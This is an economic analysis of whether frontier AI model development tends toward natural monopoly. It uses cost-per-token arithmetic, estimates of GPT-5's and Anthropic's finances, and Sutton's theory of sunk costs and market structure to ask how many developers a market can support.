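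| Tokens served over the model's life | Development cost per million tokens | Average cost per million tokens | Extra spending if two firms share the market |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 quadrillion | $5.00 | $5.50 | 91% |
| 10 quadrillion | $0.50 | $1.00 | 50% |
| 100 quadrillion | $0.05 | $0.55 | 9% |

The first tenfold increase in volume saves $4.50 per million tokens and the second saves 45 cents. In a market of 10 quadrillion tokens, one firm would spend $10 billion and two firms would spend $15 billion between them, which is 50% more. In a market of 100 quadrillion tokens, one firm would spend $55 billion and two would spend $60 billion, which is about 9% more. As with the app, a single firm is always cheaper, but by a smaller percentage as the market grows.

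That holds only while *F* stays at $5 billion. If the developer responds to a tenfold larger market by spending $50 billion on a better model, the average cost at 100 quadrillion tokens is again $1.00, and a rival that matches the model faces the same 50 percent penalty.

A rival a tenth of the size that spends a tenth as much on development has the same average cost. If it spends $500 million and serves one quadrillion tokens, it pays 50 cents in fixed costs and 50 cents in variable costs per million tokens. The total of $1.00 equals that of the developer that spends $5 billion and serves 10 quadrillion. The smaller firm has a worse model, and whether it loses customers as a result depends on how much they value quality. Economies of scale therefore favour the largest firm to the extent that its rivals must match its spending to keep their customers.

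Real accounts show some spreading. Epoch AI collected revenue and compute spending for three developers, using press reports of the company's own projections for Anthropic and the listing documents for the two others. Dividing each kind of spending by revenue gives:

| Company and period | Revenue | R&D compute per dollar of revenue | Inference compute per dollar of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
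| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.5 billion | $0.91 | $0.60 |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $53 million | $2.68 | $0.72 |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $27 million | $6.78 | $0.33 |

Anthropic spent about 29 times as much on R&D compute as MiniMax but had 85 times the revenue, so it had to recover much less of that spending from each dollar of sales. Inference costs show no such pattern. Some of the difference may reflect age, since a young company spends on research before its revenue arrives, and three firms are a very small sample. Revenue is also an imperfect measure of output, because a better model can earn more per token. With those reservations, the comparison is consistent with the cost claim, and the saving is in development cost, as in the formula.

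### The natural-monopoly argument and its critics

Shortly before ChatGPT appeared, Tejas Narechania, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022) that some applications of machine learning may be natural monopolies. This applies particularly to those that are expensive to develop, need costly computation to optimise, and have strong network effects, meaning that each additional user makes the product more valuable to the others. Narechania argued that public regulation usually works better than competition in such markets, and proposed regulating these applications somewhat as governments have regulated railways, electricity grids and telephone networks, with rules on service as well as prices. Narechania saw this as a way to deal with intrusive data collection and biased results.

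Vipra and Korinek (2023) applied the argument to foundation models and based it more directly on falling average cost. A newcomer has to spend as much as the leader before it has any customers, and the leader can set a price that the newcomer can't match without a loss. Competition therefore leaves one firm or a few, and governments have to decide whether to regulate them.

In *Antitrust and Platform Monopoly* (2021), the antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp had already disputed the last steps in the case of the big internet platforms. He argued that the closer one looks at these platforms, the less they resemble winner-take-all markets. He thought that competition could work in most of them, and that antitrust cases, which deal with one firm's conduct at a time, generally suit such varied businesses better than broad regulation. The same objection applies to AI developers if their models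 differ in ways customers care about, as the app example suggested. A programmer would not give up a model that writes better code for the 9 percent cost saving from having a single supplier.

The economist Harold Demsetz raised an older objection in *Why Regulate Utilities?* (1968). He pointed out that a single producer need not charge a monopoly price, because many firms can bid for the right to be that producer, and the one offering customers the best terms wins. AI developers compete in a similar way whenever a new generation of models appears. But Demsetz's bidders name their price before they build anything, so the losers lose little, while AI developers have to build first. A developer that loses a round has already spent its money and gains by selling at any price above the cost of serving. This pushes prices down for customers but makes the next round harder to finance.

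Both objections concern the conclusions drawn from *F*/*q*, not the arithmetic. Two facts about AI do affect the arithmetic. Developers replace their models within months, and the cost of serving users has turned out to be substantial.

### GPT-5 and the short life of a model

A power line earns money for decades, while a language model may be out of date by the end of the year. Sevilla and colleagues studied what this did to the finances of GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025 and replaced with GPT-5.2 on 11 December. OpenAI doesn't publish its results by model, so they counted everything it sold during those four months, including ChatGPT subscriptions and older models, and estimated the following from press reports and company statements. (In March 2026 they revised the first version of the study, mainly by raising the estimate for inference.)

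| GPT-5's four months | Estimate |
| --- | --- |
| Revenue | $6 billion |
| Inference compute | $4 billion |
| Staff, other than R&D | $1 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $0.5 billion |
| Legal, office and administration | $0.2 billion |
| R&D in the four months before release | $5 billion |

Subtracting the cost of inference compute from revenue leaves a gross profit of about $2 billion. This is a margin of around 30 percent, compared with the 60 to 80 percent typical for software companies. Other running costs consume nearly all of this profit. OpenAI also had to pay Microsoft about a fifth of its revenue, but Sevilla and colleagues left this out because it only divides the proceeds between the two companies.

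Even the full $2 billion of gross profit covers only two fifths of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on R&D in the four months before it launched GPT-5. At that rate, GPT-5 would have needed about ten months on sale to recoup the R&D spending, but it was on sale for only four. Sevilla and colleagues noted that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken the base model within three months of the launch.

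The $5 billion is the weakest number in the calculation. It is a third of their estimate for OpenAI's R&D spending in 2025, to cover the four months between the previous major release, o3, in April and GPT-5. Including the earlier reasoning models that led to GPT-5 would raise the cost. But some of what OpenAI learned went into GPT-5's successors, so charging all of the cost to GPT-5 overstates the loss. A developer's fixed cost pays for both parameters, which lose their commercial value in months, and know-how, which lasts longer.

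Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Sam Altman of OpenAI are more optimistic, according to Sevilla and colleagues. Both argue that each model earns enough to cover its own R&D, and that the company loses money only because it is already paying for the next, larger one. Suppose a company spends $1 billion developing a model. The next year, the model earns $2 billion above its serving costs, while the company spends $4 billion on its successor. The company loses $2 billion that year, even though the model has earned twice what it cost to develop. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument fails if models go out of date before they recover their R&D costs, which on these estimates is what happened to GPT-5.

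Anthropic's figures for 2026 fit Amodei's account much better. In the second and third quarters, Anthropic took in $28.5 billion and spent about $15.5 billion on all compute, including compute for future models. The remaining $13 billion is about three times the $4.1 billion it reportedly spent on R&D compute in 2025, and nearly twice its 2025 spending on everything except inference. Some development of the models on sale took place in early 2026, so they cost more to develop than the 2025 figures show, but the gap is large enough to cover much of that extra cost.

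The two cases differ mostly in how fast revenue grows. According to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026), the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. When revenue grows that fast, past development costs look small next to current revenue. If growth slowed while each new model still cost several times as much as the last, those costs would be harder to recover. Anthropic has told investors not to expect comparable growth.

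A short life also affects large and small sellers unequally. Here is the average cost of a million tokens for two firms that each spend $5 billion on a model and 50 cents on serving a million tokens:

| Tokens sold per month | Model sells for 12 months | Model sells for 4 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 quadrillion | $0.92 | $1.75 |
| 0.1 quadrillion | $4.67 | $13.00 |

Shortening the model's life from twelve months to four triples the cost gap between the two firms, from $3.75 to $11.25 per million tokens. Rapid replacement therefore makes volume more valuable, which in this respect strengthens the natural-monopoly argument. But it also weakens the leader's hold on that volume, because customers have a reason to consider other suppliers every few months and the leader's old model no longer protects its position.

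### The cost of serving users

OpenAI's inference bill during GPT-5's four months was $4 billion, not much less than its R&D bill before that period, although illustrations of economies of scale in AI often make the cost of answering a question tiny. The two bills together came to $1.50 for every dollar of revenue. With twice the usage at the same prices and the same cost per token, the figure would have fallen to $1.08. Further usage on the same terms could have brought it close to 67 cents, but no lower.

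Many people who use these products don't pay. Sevilla and colleagues calculated from press reports that free users accounted for 40 to 50 percent of OpenAI's inference spending in 2025. Free users add to *q* and to the cost of serving but bring in no subscription revenue, though OpenAI has begun to show some of them advertisements. If a company counts all its users, adding free ones lowers its development cost per user but increases its losses.

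Serving makes up an even larger share of the total cost for models that reason at length. If a model again costs $5 billion to develop and 50 cents per million tokens to run, and it answers a trillion questions over its life, the development cost is half a cent per question.

| Length of each answer | Serving cost per question | Total cost per question | Saving per question from doubling the number of questions |
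| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 tokens | 0.025 cents | 0.525 cents | 48% |
| 20,000 tokens | 1 cent | 1.5 cents | 17% |

When answers are short, development accounts for almost the whole cost, so a firm with twice as many customers has nearly half the cost per question. When answers are long, serving accounts for two thirds of the cost. Economies of scale have to be measured per answer, because that is what customers buy. Longer answers cut the average cost of a million tokens from $10.50 to 75 cents, so a wordier model would look more efficient if measured per token, even though each answer costs almost three times as much.

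Serving many users can also lower *c* itself, because the chips are used more fully. This would be a different kind of economy of scale, which the calculations above leave out.

### What Anthropic's accounts add

Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing in October 2026, making a leading developer's audited accounts public, and added third-quarter results in November. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) and *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (MarketWatch, 2026) describe the amended filing. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, or 58 percent of revenue, up from 48 percent in the second, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (TMTPost, 2026). The same ratio for the third quarter of 2025 can be calculated from the year-on-year growth rates that MarketWatch quotes.

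| Quarter | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute per dollar of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $1.4 billion | about $2.1 billion | $1.49 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | about $5.6 billion | $0.48 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $0.58 |

Over the year, revenue grew twelvefold and compute spending not quite fivefold, roughly what one would expect of a company spreading a large development cost over many more customers. This doesn't prove that explanation, because the totals combine research with serving, and because better models and a shift towards higher-paying customers would also raise revenue per unit of compute. But the fall from $1.49 to about 50 cents is large, and it happened while Anthropic was spending more on compute than ever.

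The ratio then reversed direction. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Anthropic's revenue rose by about $5.4 billion and its compute bill by about $4.3 billion, or roughly 80 cents for each additional dollar of revenue. Total operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion, and an operating profit of $974 million, the only one in seven quarters, became a loss of $567 million.

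Anthropic gave two main reasons for the loss. The first was a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations, which is unrelated to scale. The second was $5 billion of compute bought under short-term commitments, which in Anthropic's words "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts. Excluding the donation charge and stock-based pay, Anthropic still made a profit, but its adjusted operating margin fell from 19 to 15 percent.

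The short-term purchases show a weakness in the formula, which assumes that *c* is constant. If demand grows faster than data centres can be built, a developer has to bid for scarce chips, and the next million tokens cost more to serve than the last. Scarcity plausibly explains what happened in 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, demand for tokens appeared in May to be growing much faster than supply. During such a shortage, growth raises the cost of serving each token while it spreads the development cost over more tokens. Price cuts that came with new models, together with contractual discounts, also reduced the margin, taking about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the two quarters.

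Reported net losses are a poor guide to what models cost to develop or how that cost is spread over users. Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but nearly all of it came from its convertible notes, a form of debt that turns into shares, which rose in value with the company. The operating loss over the same period was $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion of it. By that measure, Anthropic had used only about $10 billion of its investors' money to reach the frontier.

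By the end of September 2026, Anthropic had committed to spending about $895 billion, most of it on compute and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within a year and about half the total due by the end of 2030. It expects long-term capacity, including its own data centres, to replace its expensive short-term purchases. At the end of October, its revenue was running at about $81 billion a year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

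Commitments like these turn much of the cost of inference from a marginal cost into a fixed one. A developer that rents chips by the hour can stop renting when customers leave, so its spending on inference varies with use. A developer with a contract to 2030 owes the same amount even if they leave. Until its chips are full, serving one more customer costs it little beyond electricity, and each customer it loses leaves a larger share of the fixed cost to be covered by the rest. Long contracts lower the price of each chip-hour, but a firm can afford them only if its sales keep up with the capacity it has ordered.

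## Competition in quality and the number of firms a market can hold

A developer that has to recover several billion dollars needs many customers. The number of developers that can survive depends on this fixed cost, on how much customers spend in total, and on how much of that money competition leaves as profit.

### How many firms can cover a given cost

A simple way to count them comes from the economist John Sutton's book *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), which *The Economics of Entry* (2001), a paper from the Phoenix Center in the United States, restates step by step. Suppose that customers spend a total of *S* on a product whatever its price, and that *N* identical firms each decide how much to sell. (Economists call this Cournot competition.) The price then settles at *N*/(*N* − 1) times marginal cost, so each firm keeps 1/*N* of its revenue as gross profit. Since its revenue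 is *S*/*N*, its gross profit is *S*/*N*<sup>2</sup>. Firms keep entering until one more could not cover the fixed cost *F*, which gives

*N* = √(*S*/*F*), rounded down.

In a $100 billion market where each developer spends $5 billion on its model, four firms would each take in $25 billion and keep a quarter of it, $6.25 billion, which covers the cost of the model. Five firms would each take in $20 billion and keep a fifth, $4 billion, so all of them would lose money. The market therefore has room for four firms, even though a single firm could serve it more cheaply. If customers' spending rises to $400 billion and a model still costs $5 billion, there is room for eight.

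Polo (2019), in *Entry games and free entry equilibria*, surveyed the standard models of competition and found that in all of them a larger market holds more firms and a higher fixed cost means fewer. How fast the number of firms grows with the market depends on how the products compete. If the market grows eightfold, the formula above gives about 2.8 times as many firms. In one of the models surveyed, where each product competes only with its closest neighbours, the number doubles. In another, where every product appeals to some buyers for reasons of taste, it grows almost eightfold.

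Korinek and Vipra argued in 2024 that the number of developers a market of a given size can support was shrinking fast because the cost of a frontier model was rising. They added that better models also enlarge the market, and that it was unclear whether costs or expected profits would rise faster. Suppose customers' spending grows 3.5-fold in a year, more slowly than the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew in the first part of 2026. If development cost grows 2.4-fold, like the cost of the largest final training runs, the formula implies that the market can hold about a fifth more firms. If development cost grows fourfold, like Anthropic's total compute bill, the market can hold slightly fewer.

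But this treats the cost of a model and the size of the market as separate trends. Developers consider the size of the market when they decide how much to spend.

### Spending that grows with the market

Sutton's main contribution was to separate two kinds of sunk, or unrecoverable, cost. Technology or regulation sets exogenous sunk costs, such as the cost of the smallest efficient factory or a licence fee, and these matter less as a market grows. Firms choose to incur endogenous sunk costs, chiefly advertising and research, because they raise what customers will pay. In a larger market, a better product earns its extra margin on more sales, so every firm has a reason to spend more, and a firm that doesn't match its rivals loses customers. The extra profit from growth can then go into larger budgets for existing firms and leave no room for new ones.

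In Sutton's model, firms choose their quality *u* after entering the market and before selling. Each buyer picks the product with the most quality per dollar, so a product that is 10 percent better can sell alongside the others at a price 10 percent higher. The fixed cost of quality grows as *u*<sup>*b*</sup>, so doubling quality quadruples the fixed cost if *b* is 2, and a 10 percent improvement multiplies it by nearly seven if *b* is 20.

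The number of firms follows in three steps:

- If one firm raises its quality by 1 percent and its rivals do nothing, its gross profit rises by 2(*N* − 1)<sup>2</sup>/*N* percent.
- The improvement raises its fixed cost by *b* percent.
- Entry has already pushed gross profit down to the level of the fixed cost, so the two percentages apply to the same amount of money. Firms stop improving their products when the percentages are equal.

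Setting 2(*N* − 1)<sup>2</sup>/*N* equal to *b* and rearranging gives

*N* + 1/*N* − 2 = *b*/2.

The number of firms *N* does not depend on the market's size *S*. Each firm spends *S*/*N*<sup>2</sup>, so a market ten times as large has the same number of firms, each spending ten times as much. Costs rise in proportion to the market because a larger market leads each firm to spend more.

The formula is exact only if the whole fixed cost varies with quality in this way. If firms also pay a set-up cost unrelated to quality, it holds approximately once the market is very large. As the market grows towards that size, the number of firms can rise or fall. Ford and Stern (2011), in *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare*, work through a case with *b* = 2 in which it rises and then falls. Below a certain market size, no firm invests in quality, and market growth brings in more firms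 until there are about 3.1 (a fraction because the number of firms is treated as continuous). Above that size, firms compete on quality, and their number gradually falls towards 2.6.

Fewer firms need not be bad for buyers. With Ford and Stern's numbers, a market a hundred times larger than that threshold has products about ten times as good at prices only about 10 percent higher.

More rivals can lead each firm to spend less. In Sutton's model, spending per firm is highest with three firms and falls as more enter, because each has a smaller share of sales from which to recover the cost of an improvement. Total industry spending keeps rising. *Power Couple?* (2026), a model of AI developers and their energy supply, finds that competition between developers lowers the return to expanding capability, although demand still drives their decisions when the potential market is large.

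### What a scaling law implies for the number of firms

To apply the formula to AI, suppose that development cost is proportional to compute, *C*, and that quality, as buyers value it, is proportional to *C*<sup>*m*</sup>. Raising quality by a factor of *k* then multiplies cost by *k*<sup>1/*m*</sup>, so *b* = 1/*m*. A scaling law relates compute only to loss, so estimating *m* also requires an assumption about how loss affects what buyers will pay.

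*A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026), which works out how large a model a profit-seeking developer should train, mentions the inverse of the reducible loss as one possible measure of quality. The paper assumes a single seller and leaves competition to later work, but the same measure fits into Sutton's formula. The table, which is an illustration and not a forecast, shows how the answer changes with this and other measures of quality.

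| How buyers value quality | *m* | Extra price buyers would pay for ten times the compute | *b* | Number of firms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inverse of total loss, Chinchilla formula (from Chinchilla's budget to ten times as much) | 0.016 | 4% | 65 | about 34 |
| Inverse of total loss, Kaplan's formula | 0.05 | 12% | 20 | about 12 |
| Inverse of reducible loss, Chinchilla formula | 0.155 | 43% | 6.5 | about 5 |
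| A steeper valuation | 0.5 | 216% | 2 | between 2 and 3 |

An exponent as small as 0.05 limits the number of firms because entry makes margins thin, and thin margins make small differences in quality valuable. Suppose 20 developers each have 5 percent of the market. Each earns a gross profit of 5 percent of its revenue, or 0.25 percent of total spending, and puts all of it into development. If one of them doubles its budget, its model becomes 3.5 percent better under Kaplan's formula. Its market share rises to 8.1 percent and its gross profit to 0.65 percent of total spending. The extra profit of 0.40 percent exceeds the extra outlay of 0.25 percent, so the others have to follow, and some will drop out. With 12 developers, doubling the budget would bring in an extra 0.56 percent but cost an extra 0.69 percent, so nobody does it.

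In the table, the Chinchilla formula gives 34 firms or 5, depending only on whether buyers care about total loss or the part that developers can still reduce. The kind of work customers want done matters just as much. In the earlier example, a model's chance of a mistake at each step of a job falls from 5 to 3.5 percent. Ten times the compute cuts reducible loss by the same proportion, so we can suppose that it also cuts the chance of a mistake this much, and that buyers pay according to the share of jobs completed without a mistake.

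- In the 20-step job, *m* is then about 0.14, and the market holds five or six firms.
- In a 100-step job, the share rises from 0.6 to 2.8 percent, almost a fivefold increase. Then *m* is about 0.68, and the market holds only two.
- If the chance of a mistake was already as low as 0.1 percent, ten times the compute raises the share of completed 100-step jobs only from 90 to 93 percent, and the market could hold about 40.

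So the same scaling law is compatible with a market of two firms or 40. The market holds fewer firms when customers bring longer and harder jobs that current models mostly fail, and more when models already do nearly everything customers ask.

The formula also describes a settled market, which AI is not. In Sutton's model, a firm spends 1/*N* of its revenue on development, which reaches 38 percent in the most concentrated row of the table. Anthropic spent 91 percent of its revenue on R&D compute alone in 2025, because it was spending for customers it expected to have later.

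Polo describes a simpler model of endogenous sunk costs that gives another reason for caution. In this model, the price is fixed and firms compete only through advertising. Each firm's market share is proportional to its advertising budget raised to a power *g*. If *g* is 1.5, a firm that spends twice as much as a rival sells 2.8 times as much, and no more than three firms can survive in a market of any size. If *g* is 1 or less, the number of firms grows without limit as the market does. If compute took the place of advertising and buyers divided their spending in proportion to quality, *g* would equal *m*, and no row of the table would imply a limit on the number of firms. Sutton's formula gives a limit for the same values because his firms also compete on price, which thins their margins.

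Sutton's followers use his theory to find the minimum level of concentration in an industry, but not to predict the exact number of firms. Sutton's *Market Structure* (2007) reviews fifteen years of research on this "bounds approach".

### Whether a slightly worse model can sell

The firms in Sutton's formula all end up with the same quality. In practice developers differ, but in the example with 12 firms, a firm could not survive by spending less on development and charging less. Each of the 12 charges about 9 percent more than marginal cost. A rival with a tenth of their development budget would have a model 11 percent worse, and would have to charge 3 percent less than marginal cost to attract any buyers.

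*Natural Oligopolies* (Shaked and Sutton, 1983) studied this problem before Sutton's book, using products that differ only in quality. At equal prices every buyer would choose the best product, though richer buyers would pay more for it. If all buyers would still choose the best product when every firm sold at its marginal cost, only a limited number of firms can sell at a profit, however large the market and however small the fixed costs. Competition among the best few products pushes their prices so low that even the poorest buyer prefers one of them to an inferior product sold at cost. Shaked and Sutton called this a natural oligopoly.

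The limit depends on how much buyers differ. When serving costs nothing, the inequalities in Shaked and Sutton's proof imply that, for every firm except the one with the worst product, the richest customer must have at least twice the income of the poorest. If incomes in the market range tenfold, there is room for at most four firms. (Willingness to pay can take the place of income.)

Shaked and Sutton expected natural oligopolies where better quality comes mainly from research, because marginal cost then rises little with quality. Pre-training fits this description fairly well. Longer reasoning doesn't, since every token adds to the cost of an answer. If a better answer costs three times as much to produce, some customers will prefer the cheaper one even when both sell at cost, and the limit on the number of firms disappears. Their result also allows any number of firms to sell an identical,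 lesser product at cost, alongside the few with better ones. Companies that host the same open-weight model are in roughly that position.

If many customers are content with a model that is good enough, the market splits between frontier models and cheaper ones. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), a scenario analysis, projects that the cost of a frontier training run will rise from about $1.5 billion in 2026 to $18 billion in 2030, or $38 billion if the shortage of memory chips persists. It projects that the cost of matching the previous generation's capability will fall over the same period from tens of millions of dollars to about $5 million. The wide gap between these costs follows from the assumption that followers can keep building on free models. In this scenario, a minority of customers with demanding work pays for the development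 of frontier models.

With a split like this, good-enough models would have many suppliers, because the cost of making one would be trivial compared with sales. At the frontier, the effect depends on whether developers can cut their budgets. Suppose only $20 billion of a $100 billion market goes to customers who need the best model. If a frontier model still costs $5 billion, the first formula allows two firms there instead of four. In Sutton's quality model the number of firms stays the same, but each spends a fifth as much. Developers that have already ordered chips for a much larger market would find it hard to cut spending that far. The scenario analysis describes the risk of this mismatch between the money going into data centres and the number of customers who will pay premium prices.

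### Models that differ in kind

All of this assumes that customers agree on which model is best, but they may not. A programmer and a novelist can rank the same two models in opposite orders, as can two companies that work in different languages. When customers disagree, a developer doesn't have to beat the leader at everything to keep its customers.

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) models developers that compete on several capabilities at once, such as mathematics, coding and science, and differ in how effectively they turn investment into progress on each. It presents evidence that the frontier has become more crowded, while developers have kept distinct strengths and customers have spread their use across more developers. One would expect this pattern if models differ in kind. But the paper assumes that developers maximise how often they win comparisons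 with rivals, not profit, so it can't show whether all of them cover their costs.

Product variety does not guarantee many firms either. *Multiproduct Firms and Market Structure* (Shaked and Sutton, 1990) points out that economic models in which products differ in kind usually allow either a market of many firms with one product each or a market of a few firms with many products each. A large AI developer can build a coding model, a small fast model and a model for scientists from the same pre-training run. A specialist has to pay for its own base model or start from someone else's. A niche protects the specialist less when more of the improvements made for one use carry over to others.

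Many customers also use several models. A company's software can send routine questions to a cheap model and difficult ones to an expensive one. Each kind of task then works like a separate market with its own value of *m*. For sorting emails, *m* is close to zero and many suppliers can compete, while for long programming jobs it may be high enough that only two or three can. One customer may therefore support both a cheap supplier and a frontier developer.

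Some things discourage customers from using several developers' models. Korinek and Vipra observe that a flat monthly subscription gives people little reason to pay for a second one, and suggest that services offering several developers' models for one fee would help. Business customers also put work into fitting a model to their needs. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) studies a company that adapts a developer's model for its own users and learns to do so more cheaply as they use it. If that skill applies only to the first developer's model, an entrant has to offer something better or cheaper to win the company over. When the first developer releases more information about its model, adapting the model gets cheaper, but switching to a competitor can also get easier.

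### Price competition that leaves nothing for development

In the theory of entry, low prices can cause concentration, even though they look like evidence against it. *The Economics of Entry* multiplies the first formula by a factor φ, which is higher when firms compete more gently on price, so each firm's gross profit is φ*S*/*N*<sup>2</sup>. With $100 billion of spending and a $5 billion development cost, the market holds four firms if φ is 1, two if it is 0.2 and only one if it is 0.05. When φ is 0, firms sell identical products and undercut each other until the price equals marginal cost, which is called Bertrand competition. A second firm that expected this price war would not pay $5 billion to join it, so only one firm enters, and it charges a monopoly price.

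In late 2024 Korinek and Vipra thought that competition between AI developers was close to this extreme. On a leaderboard where people voted for the better of two answers, OpenAI's top-ranked model had a 55 percent chance of beating Google's and a 58 percent chance of beating Anthropic's fourth-ranked model. Customers therefore lost little by choosing the cheapest of these models.

*The Reverse Big Push* (2026), a model of how AI spreads through a regional economy, states the condition for a supplier to train a frontier model at all:

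(price − marginal cost) × expected usage over the model's life ≥ training cost.

For a $5 billion model, cutting the margin from 50 to 25 cents per million tokens doubles the usage needed to recover the cost, from 10 to 20 quadrillion tokens. If the margin is zero, no amount of usage recovers it.

Real developers can escape this trap. They can make a better or different model, which is a further reason to spend on quality. The shortage of chips can also protect their margins. Bertrand's result assumes that a firm that cuts its price can serve every customer it attracts, but a developer whose data centres are full can't. Firms that must build capacity before they compete on price can end up with the margins of Cournot competition, where the price stays above marginal cost. The Cournot formulas above are therefore a reasonable starting point for AI while computing capacity is scarce, and a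 worse one if it becomes plentiful.

Investors may also fund losses for years in the hope of a monopoly later. Korinek and Vipra compare AI with the digital platforms of the early 2000s. Many firms followed a first mover into those markets and lost money, each hoping to be the survivor, until the losses became unsustainable and only one or a few remained. On this view, today's fierce competition does not rule out a concentrated market later.

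A sole survivor might still have to keep its prices low if others could easily take its place. According to the theory of contestable markets, which Polo also reviews, a rival could enter whenever the price rose above average cost, undercut the incumbent, and leave before the incumbent responded. This assumes that customers switch at once and that the rival has the same technology and can recover its whole investment when it leaves. The theory inspired the deregulation of American airlines in the late 1970s, since an airline can move its aircraft to another route. But the incumbents kept their hold on busy airports because they owned the best take-off and landing slots. Like an airline moving its aircraft, an AI developer can rent its chips to someone else, but it can't recover what it spent on experiments and training once its model is out of date. A challenger therefore has to expect to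 stay in the market long enough to earn that money back.

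## Other advantages of size: chips, serving, user data and research automation

Scaling laws do not include prices, so two developers can carry out the same training run and spend very different amounts, because one pays less for each chip-hour or needed fewer experiments to find the design. A large firm may have both advantages. It may also serve each customer more cheaply and learn more from its customers.

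### Chips and power

Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate from early 2024 that Nvidia controlled 98 percent of the market for data-centre graphics chips. A seller with that much of the market can charge far more for a chip than it costs to make. Small customers have to pay that price, but large ones can design their own chips and hire a factory to make them. Google did this with its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and Amazon and Microsoft have worked on chips of their own.

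Designing a chip is a fixed cost. Suppose the design costs $1 billion and saves $5,000 on every chip. Over 20,000 chips, it adds $50,000 to the cost of each, ten times the saving. The firm breaks even at 200,000 chips, and at 2 million the design costs only $500 a chip. Beyond that, more volume barely lowers the design cost per chip.

Few firms operate on that scale. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, the equivalent of roughly 5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million and Anthropic probably to more than 1 million. On the assumptions above, all three could justify designing a chip, but a start-up with 10,000 chips could not. The advantage therefore favours a handful of firms over everyone else much more than it favours Google over Anthropic.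 Smaller firms can get some of the benefit by renting, since about half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which has outside customers.

Discounts for bulk buying are harder to measure, because companies rarely disclose what they pay per chip. Anthropic's short-term purchases showed that a big customer in a hurry can pay more. Anthropic agreed to rent all of one data centre, Colossus 1, and part of another from its competitor xAI for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 holds the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. If the full $15 billion paid for Colossus 1 alone, the price would be $5.70 per chip-hour, compared with the $1.50 to $3.00 that Denain and Wu assumed for training runs. The true rate is lower because the deal also covers chips at the second site, but Epoch AI still suspects a large premium. Epoch AI also thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely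 cause of a 30 percent rise in the price of a GPU-hour in the first months of the year. Small firms that rent by the hour pay that increase too, so it did not help them catch up.

Buying electricity works in a similar way. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. The size of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. A small developer can't order a gigawatt from an electricity company, but it can rent part of a data centre that another company has connected to the grid.

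The biggest buyers of compute cannot outgrow the rest indefinitely. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If their share starts at 20 percent and grows by a third each year, it reaches 40 percent in two and a half years and about 80 percent in five. After that they can grow only as fast as the chip industry. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the capacity added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year.

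### Renting from competitors

Most of Anthropic's suppliers are also its rivals. Its October filing listed agreements worth about $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, according to the Chinese news site 虎嗅网's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026). *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) also reports up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs" and could learn about its business from its orders. The same three companies have invested in Anthropic and buy its models.

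Whether these companies can use their data centres to hold back a competitor depends on how easily it can switch suppliers. In 2024, when Microsoft had begun developing competing models, Korinek and Vipra thought it could use its exclusive cloud contract to hold back OpenAI. OpenAI has since signed contracts with Google and Amazon. A supplier that turns away a competitor also loses the rent, and damages its own investment if it holds shares in that competitor. xAI built Colossus 1 for its own models but chose to rent it to a competitor. On the other hand, all suppliers need chips at the same time during a shortage, so having four suppliers protects Anthropic less than it would in a normal market.

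Being able to switch chip suppliers is itself expensive. Anthropic told investors that it had spent years building software that assigns each job to Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's or AMD's chips. That software is another fixed cost, which a developer with a small compute budget would struggle to justify.

Anthropic is also moving towards sites of its own. Under its Anthropic Direct programme, partners find the land and power and run the buildings, and Anthropic leases the compute for five years at a cost of $125.2 billion. Anthropic expects "long-term economic advantages" from the programme, but Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that slower demand would put heavy pressure on the company's margins.

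The firm that owns the most chips does not necessarily have the most compute for frontier work, either. Google also uses its compute for cloud customers and for recommending videos and advertisements. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind gets slightly under half of Google's compute, and could not tell whether DeepMind had more than OpenAI at the end of 2025. Anthropic spent just over 40 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in both 2024 and 2025, but still reached the frontier.

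### Serving many users at once

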